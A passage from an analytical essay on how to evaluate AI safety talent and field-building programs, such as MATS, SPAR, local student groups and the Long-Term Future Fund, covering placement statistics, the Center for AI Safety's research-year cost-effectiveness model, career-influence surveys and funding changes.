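| LASR Labs | — | — | £15,000, plus food and flights | 3 at NeurIPS 2025 | 90% of alumni | — |
| Anthropic Fellows | — | — | About $125,000 | 80%+ of first cohort published | — | — |
| SPAR | 6,000 | 500+ expected (about 8%) | — | 50+ in total | About 80 people, including Kairos's other programs | — |
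| FAR.AI workshops | By invitation | 80 at the first | — | — | Doesn't apply | — |

The support column covers only what participants receive, so it leaves out staff, offices and mentors' time. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters checked 17 programs and found only one that published its full cost per outcome.

### High placement without any teaching

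The figures in the jobs column depend heavily on whom a program admits. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a fellowship for 100 places, and 200 of them will find a job in the field within a year whatever happens. If selection works well, 80 of the 100 people admitted may come from those 200. The fellowship can then report 80 percent placement even if it helped none of them find work. A local group that takes everyone might report 15 percent, of whom about half would have found jobs anyway. The group would then have had more effect per person than the fellowship, despite its lower placement rate.

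Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's latest round (23 percent) finished with full-time jobs in the field, but ARENA itself reports that all six had secured them before the course began. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Other centralized programs also draw on people who first trained elsewhere, including in student groups.

MATS has a similar problem. Thomas-Walters points out that 30 percent of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have found another way into the field, though perhaps a slower one.

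Programs also count alumni outcomes differently. LASR Labs counts alumni who have "gone on to work" in AI safety or security, whether or not they still do, while MATS counts those working in the field now. Kairos counts only full-time jobs at organizations it considers central to AI safety, and checked each person by hand. It found about 80 people, although SPAR alone had supported more than 800, partly because of this stricter method and partly because many SPAR participants are students who aren't looking for full-time work yet.

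Surveys of alumni are worse evidence, because successful people are more likely to reply. In a 2025 MATS survey, about 95 percent of the 106 respondents across all cohorts worked at AI safety organizations, while the MATS home page gives 75 percent for all alumni. The survey analysis also gives a figure of 50 to 80 percent or more, so the categories may not be reliable either. It describes the survey results as an upper bound.

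None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters checked had published a comparison group. Thomas-Walters suggests that the programs pool their data on applicants who narrowly missed a place and see how many work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision.

This would work best if people just above and below the cutoff were about equally promising, and some evidence suggests they are. MATS (2026) found that in three cohorts, applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards.

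Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner. He also opposed another commenter's proposal to choose fellows by lottery, because it could waste the time of mentors, who volunteer and want to work with the best applicants. That is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal to look up past applicants, which wouldn't change who gets in. Looking them up could also test Kidd's claim about speed by comparing how long each group took to find a first job.

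Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short training courses, raised a harder objection. They said the program is mostly for the best three people in a group of 15, and that comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth doesn't show how the program affected those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, but a funder could still use the proposed study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, which is a more common decision than whether a program should exist.

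Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whom employers would otherwise have hired. If an alumnus gets a job that someone equally good would have taken, the field has gained little. Thomas-Walters found almost nothing published on this. Hiring managers could say who their second choice was and how much worse that person would have been.

### Measuring programs in research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to compare very different programs by estimating how much research each one adds, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The definition assumes the work is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI systems from failing on inputs designed to fool them.

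The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives this formula for one participant:

QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

where the integral covers 60 years. The calculation is done once with the program and once without it, and the difference is the benefit. A professor's time counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's counts a tenth as much. Research done later counts for less, by 20 percent a year.

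A simple example leaves out most of these adjustments. Suppose an event for 100 research scientists costs $100,000 and gives each of them a 1 percent chance of switching to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Each scientist then adds an average of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the event adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The full model gave these results for real programs, plus the cost of simply paying a talented scientist for a year:

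| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden triggers in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
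| Summer course for undergraduates (MLSS) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The estimate for the social event may not justify funding more parties. The first stage of the calculation implies that about 300 people attended, counting anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The model's result therefore works out to an average of half a QARY per attendee, at a cost of about $17 per person.

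This estimate assumes that the event made attendees' later research very slightly more relevant, then multiplies that shift across many careers, including some professors'. The Center's staff estimated the shift by asking people in the field and adjusting their answers. They call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommend comparing participants' research records with a control group. If the true shift were a hundredth as large, the event would add 290 QARYs per $1 million, less than the undergraduate stipends add. Also, nobody could spend $1 million this way, because it would take about 190 such events.

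The Center also ran several of these programs itself, and presents the results as a starting point for discussion. The student group in the model resembles the expensive ones at Harvard and MIT rather than a reading group whose only expense is dinner. So the table shows which guesses matter most, but not whether local groups are better value than fellowships.

### Ten useful years, or three

Sam Holton tried to put AI Safety Camp on the same scale in the comments on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Holton assumed that a new researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work and costs $30,000 to produce, the upper end of Arb's summary range for the camp:

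10 / $30,000 × $1,000,000 ≈ 333 QARYs per $1 million.

Holton thought 333 was close to the Center's result for MLSS, but the Center's final figure for MLSS is 19. Its figure for undergraduate stipends is much closer to 333.

A commenter objected that the estimate was far too optimistic. Holton then applied the Center's 20 percent discount, which makes ten years of work worth about 4.5, and assumed that only half the new researchers would become scientists. He ignored the rest. This gave

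333 × 0.45 / 2 ≈ 75.

Holton added that a three-year delay before people started work would halve the result again. That leaves a little under 40, about a quarter of the model's figure for paying a talented scientist directly.

A funder who expects AI to take over most research soon might count only three useful years per person. With no other adjustments, the first calculation becomes

3 / $30,000 × $1,000,000 = 100 QARYs per $1 million.

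With Holton's discount and the assumption that half become scientists, the estimate is about 41. Counting three years instead of ten cuts the first estimate by 70 percent but the revised one by only 45 percent, because the discount already gives the later years little weight.

Recent evidence makes a short period more plausible than it was when Holton wrote. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

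METR's estimate doesn't establish the three-year figure, however, because it covers well-specified tasks at one company, and much of alignment research consists of working out how to specify the problem. People may stay useful at that for longer. AI could also make each researcher more productive. If it doubled their output, three years of work would produce as much as six years do now, and the simple estimate would be 200 instead of 100.

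How long human research stays useful affects some programs more than others. Suppose a local group produces a new researcher who needs three years to start useful work, and a fellowship helps someone start one year sooner. If human research stays useful for ten years, the group adds seven years of work and the fellowship adds one. If it stays useful for only three years, the group adds nothing and the fellowship still adds one year.

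Local groups may be faster than that. Kairos used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. At that speed, a group would still get more than two years of work from such a person within a three-year period. But Kairos bases this estimate on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of its student organizers, and an average reading group member will take longer.

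### Partners or rivals

Many people who run these programs see them as complementary. In the discussion of the camp's assessment, Kidd described a pipeline in which some programs tell people about the problem and others turn informed people into researchers who can get funding or a job. Kidd wanted funders to judge each program by how well it does its part, and to put money wherever the pipeline is narrowest. Holton agreed and called MATS a "next step" after the camp for many participants. On this view, the same person may need both a reading group and MATS, so it makes little sense to compare their cost per researcher.

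Linda Linsefors, then one of the camp's organizers, also saw the two programs as complementary but disagreed that they form a pipeline. She wrote in the comments to Arb Research that people don't move neatly from one stage to the next, and some come back to the camp to help with later projects. Because the camp accepts less experienced research leads, it can run more projects than a program built around a few famous mentors.

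SPAR's first round supports the idea that programs help each other. Four of the 11 projects that BASIS listed had supervisors from MATS, so people trained in a centralized fellowship went on to supervise students in a program run by a local group.

Programs compete for money on unequal terms. Coefficient Giving's $50 million for Kairos is 2,500 times the funding minimum that AI Safety Camp set for its next edition. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments for both research and field-building, also including money from Coefficient Giving. When one funder supports so many programs, a program it turns down may have no other source of funding. But Kairos passes some of its money to student groups, so a grant to a central organization isn't always a loss for local ones.

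Competition for mentors may matter more than competition for money. Kidd argued in 2024 that training and mentorship limited the number of new researchers more than money did. If so, another $1 million for stipends won't help much unless somebody can supervise the extra fellows. A local group takes little mentoring time from MATS if doctoral students lead its projects, but it takes more if it persuades a senior researcher to spend Saturdays with beginners.

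### Where the next dollar should go

A place at MATS costs at least $43,200, while the camp may spend $30,000 per new researcher. MATS would therefore be a more expensive way to add people to the field even if none of its fellows would have joined otherwise. The argument for MATS has to be that it produces better researchers or speeds up their careers, which is roughly what Kidd says. The comparison is unfair to MATS in one respect, because the camp's figure leaves out the cost of later training.

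The local costs of the Apart hubs in Colombia and Mexico were between $35 and $104 per person. The cost of one MATS place would cover those costs for at least 400 people. A hub could therefore be good value even if it very rarely produced a researcher, as long as it produced some.

Several findings would help a funder decide:

- **Near misses at fellowships.** If most people who narrowly miss a place give up on the field, more places would be worth paying for. If they do almost as well as those who get in, the money would do more elsewhere.
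- **How fellows got started.** If many of the best fellows first heard about alignment in a local group and knew of no other way in, local groups deserve more. If nearly all of them came through online courses and friends, they deserve less.
- **Why programs turn people away.** If good applicants miss out because there are too few mentors, funders should pay to train mentors or bring in established researchers, as FAR.AI tries to do. If mentors have places they can't fill, recruiting more people makes sense.
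- **Second choices for jobs.** If employers usually have another candidate who is just as good, neither local groups nor fellowships for beginners should get the next dollar.
- **Time to first useful work.** If members of local groups usually take several years, a funder who expects rapid AI progress should prefer fellowships.

Until someone collects this evidence, it seems reasonable to give small grants to local groups with capable organizers and to ask large programs for a comparison group before their next large grant. A $50 million grant justifies an expensive evaluation, while a few thousand dollars for dinners and books does not.

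Applicants have an easier choice, since they can usually do both. A local group takes an evening a week, and SPAR is part-time. Someone who applied to MATS, ARENA and SPAR with an average chance at each would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent. The real figure for a typical applicant is lower, because strong applicants tend to get several offers. It therefore makes sense to have something useful to do after a rejection, such as a local group.

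Applying again is also worthwhile. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 15.2 percent of returning applicants were ranked by at least one mentor's stream, compared with 6.2 percent of first-timers. Some of that gap exists because weaker applicants don't reapply. Among people who reached the final stage for empirical research, the figures were 25.9 and 14.6 percent.

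## Judging the long-term effect on the field

A fellowship could find out within two years what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place. The effect of local groups on the alignment field over five or ten years is much harder to measure, because by then most people have been through several programs. AI Safety Camp, for example, lists Apollo Research among the organizations its alumni founded. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credits a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and several people in the San Francisco Bay Area who encouraged the idea. All of them may have been necessary, but a funder who credited each with the whole of Apollo would count it several times.

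### Asking people how they got in

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has twice surveyed people about what led them into this kind of work. In late 2020, it invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good to take part, and 217 answered. Most did or wanted to do "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future and includes much besides AI.

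Respondents listed things that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above what was normal for people of similar ability and background, then picked the four most important. Later in the survey, they rated a list of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places.

The two methods gave different results. Local effective altruism groups ranked first or tied for first when respondents named influences themselves, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked 13th or 15th when respondents named their own influences, and first or second when they saw its name on the list. The survey wasn't anonymous, and many respondents worked in a field that Open Philanthropy funds, so some may have credited it out of politeness.

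Eli Rose, who analyzed the answers, found that groups and online forums together received 10 to 20 percent of the credit that respondents gave to the 34 items. Organizations received 60 to 70 percent. University groups received about two-thirds to three-quarters of the credit for groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 percent of it. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, so a typical group elsewhere received very little credit.

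These figures are weak evidence about alignment groups in particular, because only a few of the 66 were about a single topic such as AI safety. Rose's team counted Less Wrong meetups separately, so the meetup where Garrabrant got to know Demski would not have appeared among the groups. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the group they credited, and some said this was part of how it helped them.

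In 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without giving them a list to choose from. The table shows some of the answers.

| Influence | People naming it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
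| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

A quarter is a high share for groups run by volunteers on small budgets. But many of these were probably effective altruism groups, since Asya Bergal, whose team ran the survey, thinks more people entered AI safety through that movement before 2023 than do now. The low figures for MATS and the course are also out of date, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both were new.

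The sample favors field-building too. Bergal's team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do field-building, and the respondents knew who was asking. Bergal says the team tries to correct for this when it uses the data. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that field-building works, but 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer.

### The people nobody asked

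Even a perfect sample of people in the field would leave out everyone who tried a group but didn't join the field. Suppose two kinds of group have each brought in 50 researchers who would not have joined otherwise, one from 500 members and the other from 5,000. Both would look equally effective in a survey of researchers, although their conversion rates are 10 percent and 1 percent. Now suppose the second kind also put off 60 people who would otherwise have become researchers. It would have made the field smaller by ten, but the survey would still show a gain of 50.

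Rose acknowledged that the 2020 survey was mostly about success stories and could reveal little about people the community had put off. Bergal also thinks field-building can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, though she expects the good effects to be much larger. She may well be right, but surveys of only the people who stayed can't confirm this.

Smaller studies of researchers have the same gap. Everyone interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* knew about effective altruism or the rationality community, and most were active in at least one of them. This shows where researchers came from, but many other people in those communities never became researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* covers alignment researchers' psychology and opinions more than their routes into the field.

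Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a newer survey. In March 2026 Bergal was still using the 2023 results, though she warned that they were old. A better survey would start from old sign-up sheets instead of current staff lists. If ten student groups wrote to everyone who signed up in 2022, they would reach some people who left the field or never entered it, and could ask them why.

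### Which groups lasted

Most local groups leave no sign-up sheets, and it's hard even to tell which ones still exist. MIRI named 15 places on its final list of MIRIx groups. AISafety.com's directory, *Communities*, lists AI safety groups in at least six of those places as of March 2026. It also lists groups in Atlanta and Irvine, which had dropped off MIRI's list before the program ended.

| Place | Group in the 2026 directory | Activity level |
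|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | MIT AI Alignment; Harvard's AI Safety Student Team | Very active |
| Cambridge, England | Cambridge AI Safety Hub | Very active |
| Oxford | Oxford AI Safety Initiative | Very active |
| Zurich | Zurich AI Safety | Very active |
| Los Angeles | AI Safety at UCLA | Very active |
| Canberra | AI Safety Canberra | Semi-active |
| Atlanta | Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative | Very active |
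| Irvine | AI Safety Collective at Irvine | Active |

This isn't evidence that the MIRIx groups survived. The directory doesn't connect any of the newer groups with MIRIx, and students founded Harvard's in 2022. All eight places have a major university, which is probably why people started a group there twice. The second group might have formed without the first.

Nobody can calculate what share of the groups active in 2015, 2019 or 2022 still meet, because nobody seems to have kept lists from those years. The current directory can't replace those lists, since a group that closes is likely to disappear from it. Saving a copy of the directory every March would be enough to calculate a five-year survival rate by 2031.

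A group's long-term effect may be better judged by what its former members built afterwards than by whether it survived. A group can close because its founders have gone on to something better, or meet for ten years and achieve nothing. By the first measure, student groups have done surprisingly well. Three large centralized programs, MATS, BlueDot Impact and SPAR, grew out of student groups or student projects. According to 80,000 Hours, MATS started as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

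Ryan Kidd of MATS also came from a local group. He co-organized the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while doing a physics PhD there. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, failed to get into two research organizations, and joined the MATS pilot. He then sent one of its organizers a document on how to improve the program and was invited to help run it.

If Kidd's group made any of this more likely, its effect was far greater than the number of its members who became researchers would suggest. But all these examples come from tracing successful programs back to their origins, which captures cases like Los Angeles but leaves out cases like Waterloo. Stanford, Cambridge and Berkeley also had unusually good access to researchers and donors. As interest in AI grew, somebody else would probably have started similar programs, though perhaps a year or two later.

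Of the MIRIx groups, the one in Prague is the most likely to have led to a lasting program. The city has hosted the Human-Aligned AI Summer School since 2018. The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University later helped organize the school, and Tomáš Gavenčiak, the contact for MIRIxPrague, has done research with that group. This shows that one person stayed involved, but it doesn't show that the workshop led to the school. Prague also had an active effective altruism community, which may have mattered more. Workshop minutes or emails about plans for a school would be much stronger evidence of a link.

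### How much the field has grown

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It attributes some of this growth to the surge of interest in language models but thinks the growth would have been much smaller without field-building.

The timing doesn't settle whether student groups made the field grow faster. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If "a few dozen" means 36, the field grew by about 62 percent a year up to 2022 and by about 40 percent a year after that, when student groups spread widely. But the number of people joining rose from about 73 a year to about 233. Someone could cite the lower growth rate as evidence against student groups, or the larger number of people joining as evidence for them. ChatGPT also came out in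 late 2022, and it would have drawn people into the field whether or not their university had a reading group.

The headcounts are also too rough for this purpose. The 2025 analysis includes Harvard's student team as an organization with five staff, so it counts some local organizers as part of the growth they are supposed to have caused. Its author also told a reader that the search had missed some organizations, and small groups far from the main centers are probably the easiest to miss.

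Claims about alumni don't fit these totals well either. 80,000 Hours writes that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety jobs. That would be about 90 percent of the field as estimated for 2025. The field may have grown a lot since then, the estimate may be far too low, or BlueDot may define an AI safety job more broadly. Until someone finds out which, we can't use these numbers to work out what share of the field took BlueDot's courses.

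### Beyond the Bay Area and London

Local groups have spread. The AISafety.com directory lists at least 50 local or national groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, in places as far apart as Buenos Aires, Groningen and Singapore. Nobody seems to have counted researchers by location, so it's unclear whether a larger share of them now work outside those two centers.

Counts of research papers offer partial evidence. In one public database of AI safety papers, Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is the main institution on 46 papers, compared with 48 for MATS and 42 for Google DeepMind. Dedicated safety organizations or their funders accounted for 5 of the database's 9 safety papers for 2019, but only 150 of 954 for 2026. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from researchers outside the organizations that do field-building. Some of them may have attended a local group as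 students, but many are probably established researchers who became interested as AI improved. Mila, for example, was a leading center for machine learning long before most of these groups existed.

A map of where researchers work would also understate what local groups do, because the best members of a successful group often leave and would be counted at their new workplaces. Garrabrant and Demski left Los Angeles for MIRI in Berkeley, and both founders of the group in Vancouver moved on to other work. Max Nadeau, who discovered the AI safety community at Harvard, went to the Bay Area expecting to stay three days and stayed six weeks. He interned at Redwood Research and now makes grants at Coefficient Giving.

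A fairer survey would record both where each researcher lives now and where they first worked on alignment with other people. If many started in cities with no alignment employer, local groups there would deserve a closer look. If nearly all started in Berkeley, London, Oxford or Cambridge, groups elsewhere may mostly serve people who enjoy the meetings. There is nothing wrong with that, but a funder who wants more researchers might not pay for it.

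### What meetings do in other sciences

Other fields have better evidence on what happens when people meet. Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School, published in 2017 as *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Medical researchers interested in applying for a grant shared their ideas in 90-minute sessions. The experimenters assigned them to sessions at random, so some pairs met and others didn't.

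Pairs who attended the same session had a 0.28 percent chance of applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16 percent for pairs who attended different sessions, an increase of 75 percent. Who met whom was random, so a selection effect can't explain the increase. The increase was larger for pairs in the same specialty.

The absolute effect is small. In a group of 20 people there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so one session would lead to

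190 × (0.0028 − 0.0016) ≈ 0.23

additional joint applications, or one for every four or five sessions. That might still be worth 90 minutes of people's time, since a good collaboration can last for years.

In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin used a natural experiment. In 2012, the American Political Science Association canceled its annual meeting at the last minute because of Hurricane Isaac. The program was already complete, so the researchers knew who would have attended. They compared later collaboration among these people with that among participants in a similar conference that went ahead. The cancellation made people about 16 percent less likely to write a paper with another participant.

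These results support part of the case for local groups. Political scientists could already read each other's papers and send emails, and the Harvard researchers worked at the same institution, yet meeting in person still made a difference. The stronger effect within a specialty fits the story of logical induction, in which two people with the same rare interest met by chance. So few people worked on alignment in 2014 that each such meeting may have been worth more than one between two medical researchers.

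However, both studies followed people who were already researchers. They show that meetings create collaborations, but they don't test the larger claim for local groups, which is that meetings turn students into researchers. Participants in the Harvard sessions could also apply for a grant, which gave them a reason to team up soon. The hurricane study concerns a large annual conference that people travel to, which is more like one of FAR.AI's workshops than a small reading group where the same people meet every week.

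Organizers could run a version of the Harvard experiment with little extra work. A student group with many applicants for its introductory course already has to divide them into discussion groups. It could randomly assign people who are free at the same time to groups, then check a few years later who had worked together. One university would be too small, because twenty discussion groups of eight people contain 560 pairs, and an effect as large as Harvard's would add less than one collaboration among them. ENAIS or Kairos would have to pool results from many student groups over several years.

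### Do local groups add variety?

Local groups are more likely to try ideas that a central organization would overlook if they choose their ideas independently, and this independence matters more than the number of groups.

Suppose that an unusual but promising approach has a 2 percent chance of catching any one group's attention. If 100 groups choose their topics independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is

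1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

If all 100 groups follow one syllabus, which has the same 2 percent chance of including the approach, the chance that at least one group covers it is also 2 percent. With ten different syllabi, each shared by ten groups, it is about 18 percent. Ten independent groups would have that same 18 percent chance at a tenth of the cost.

Real groups are less extreme than this. Members of two groups can read the same paper and disagree with it for different reasons, and an organizer can ignore the syllabus after the first term. But introductory courses draw on a few shared curricula, and much of the money comes from one funder. In the database of safety papers, 120 papers acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund is next among philanthropic funders, with 10.

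The MIRIx groups had no syllabus, but their choice of topics is still not very encouraging. The Los Angeles and Waterloo groups both chose a problem already on MIRI's agenda, although the Los Angeles group found a new approach. The variety in the Canberra paper came from a university department as much as from a workshop.

The evidence of variety is better in applied work. The Bogotá project on drone attacks and the Mexican one on AI regulation by a middle power asked questions that few people in Berkeley would think of. Local knowledge is an advantage when the research is about local conditions, but it probably matters much less for a theorem about reinforcement learning.

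Some critics think the whole field is too isolated from other research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world apart from academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths while escaping its faults. A student group that uses the field's own curriculum and sends its best members to the field's own fellowships won't do much to reduce this isolation, but bringing in a skeptical professor of economics or law might. A group could do that without asking a central organization.

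Local groups could also keep people working on unfashionable ideas. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces the field's research directions through a collection of dated events. Value learning, the attempt to have AI systems learn what people want, mostly disappears from the collection by 2021. The only 2024 event for agent foundations, the kind of mathematical work that MIRI did, is MIRI's own change of direction. Researchers kept publishing papers on both, and directions more often merge into others than end. The collection also reflects what its compiler gathered, not how much work people did. A useful test would be to look up what local groups were reading in 2023 and see whether any were still studying the topics that larger organizations had left. If they had all moved on when the large organizations did, the claim that local groups add variety to the field would look weak.

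A more direct test would have reviewers sort the weekend projects in Apart's archive by research question, without knowing where each project came from. If projects from local hubs covered questions that online participants rarely studied, and some of those projects later influenced other researchers, the hubs would be adding useful variety. Unusual questions alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since a question can be rare because it isn't very good.

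### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

In August 2026, the field lost the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the funders that organizers could apply to directly, at any time, without knowing anyone there. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing lead manager explained that the managers closed the fund because they had other work they considered more valuable and many other funders had appeared since 2017, not because good projects were lacking. Some of the grants they liked best, including grants to individuals and for-profit companies, had also been legally awkward for the charity that hosted the fund. They chose not to pass the name on to others because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people.

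The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share the work of evaluating applications. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides how much to rely on each evaluator. The first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, roughly half of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in nine years. Several donors who trust different evaluators might support a wider range of projects than one committee would. But one of the donors is Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, so the sources of money are less varied than the list of donors suggests.

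The rest goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. Lowe Lundin's launch announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), says anyone can apply and most grants will be under $150,000. Lundin argues that the field already has many ways to find and train people but too few organizations for them to work in. Field-building is eligible, but an organizer may find it harder to make the case for another introductory course than for turning a local group into a research organization. For the latter, Lundin notes that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens.

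It is too early to know whether the new fund will serve local groups as well as the old one did. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats it as new and in need of its own evaluation, because the team and the scope have changed. Lundin has promised quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026.

The old fund's files could also help measure long-term effects. They should show who applied for money to start a career or a project as far back as 2017, and who received it. Following up the people who narrowly missed a grant would give the field something close to a comparison group over nine years, which no local group or fellowship has. EA Funds would need to keep the rejected applications, and someone would have to pay for the follow-up.
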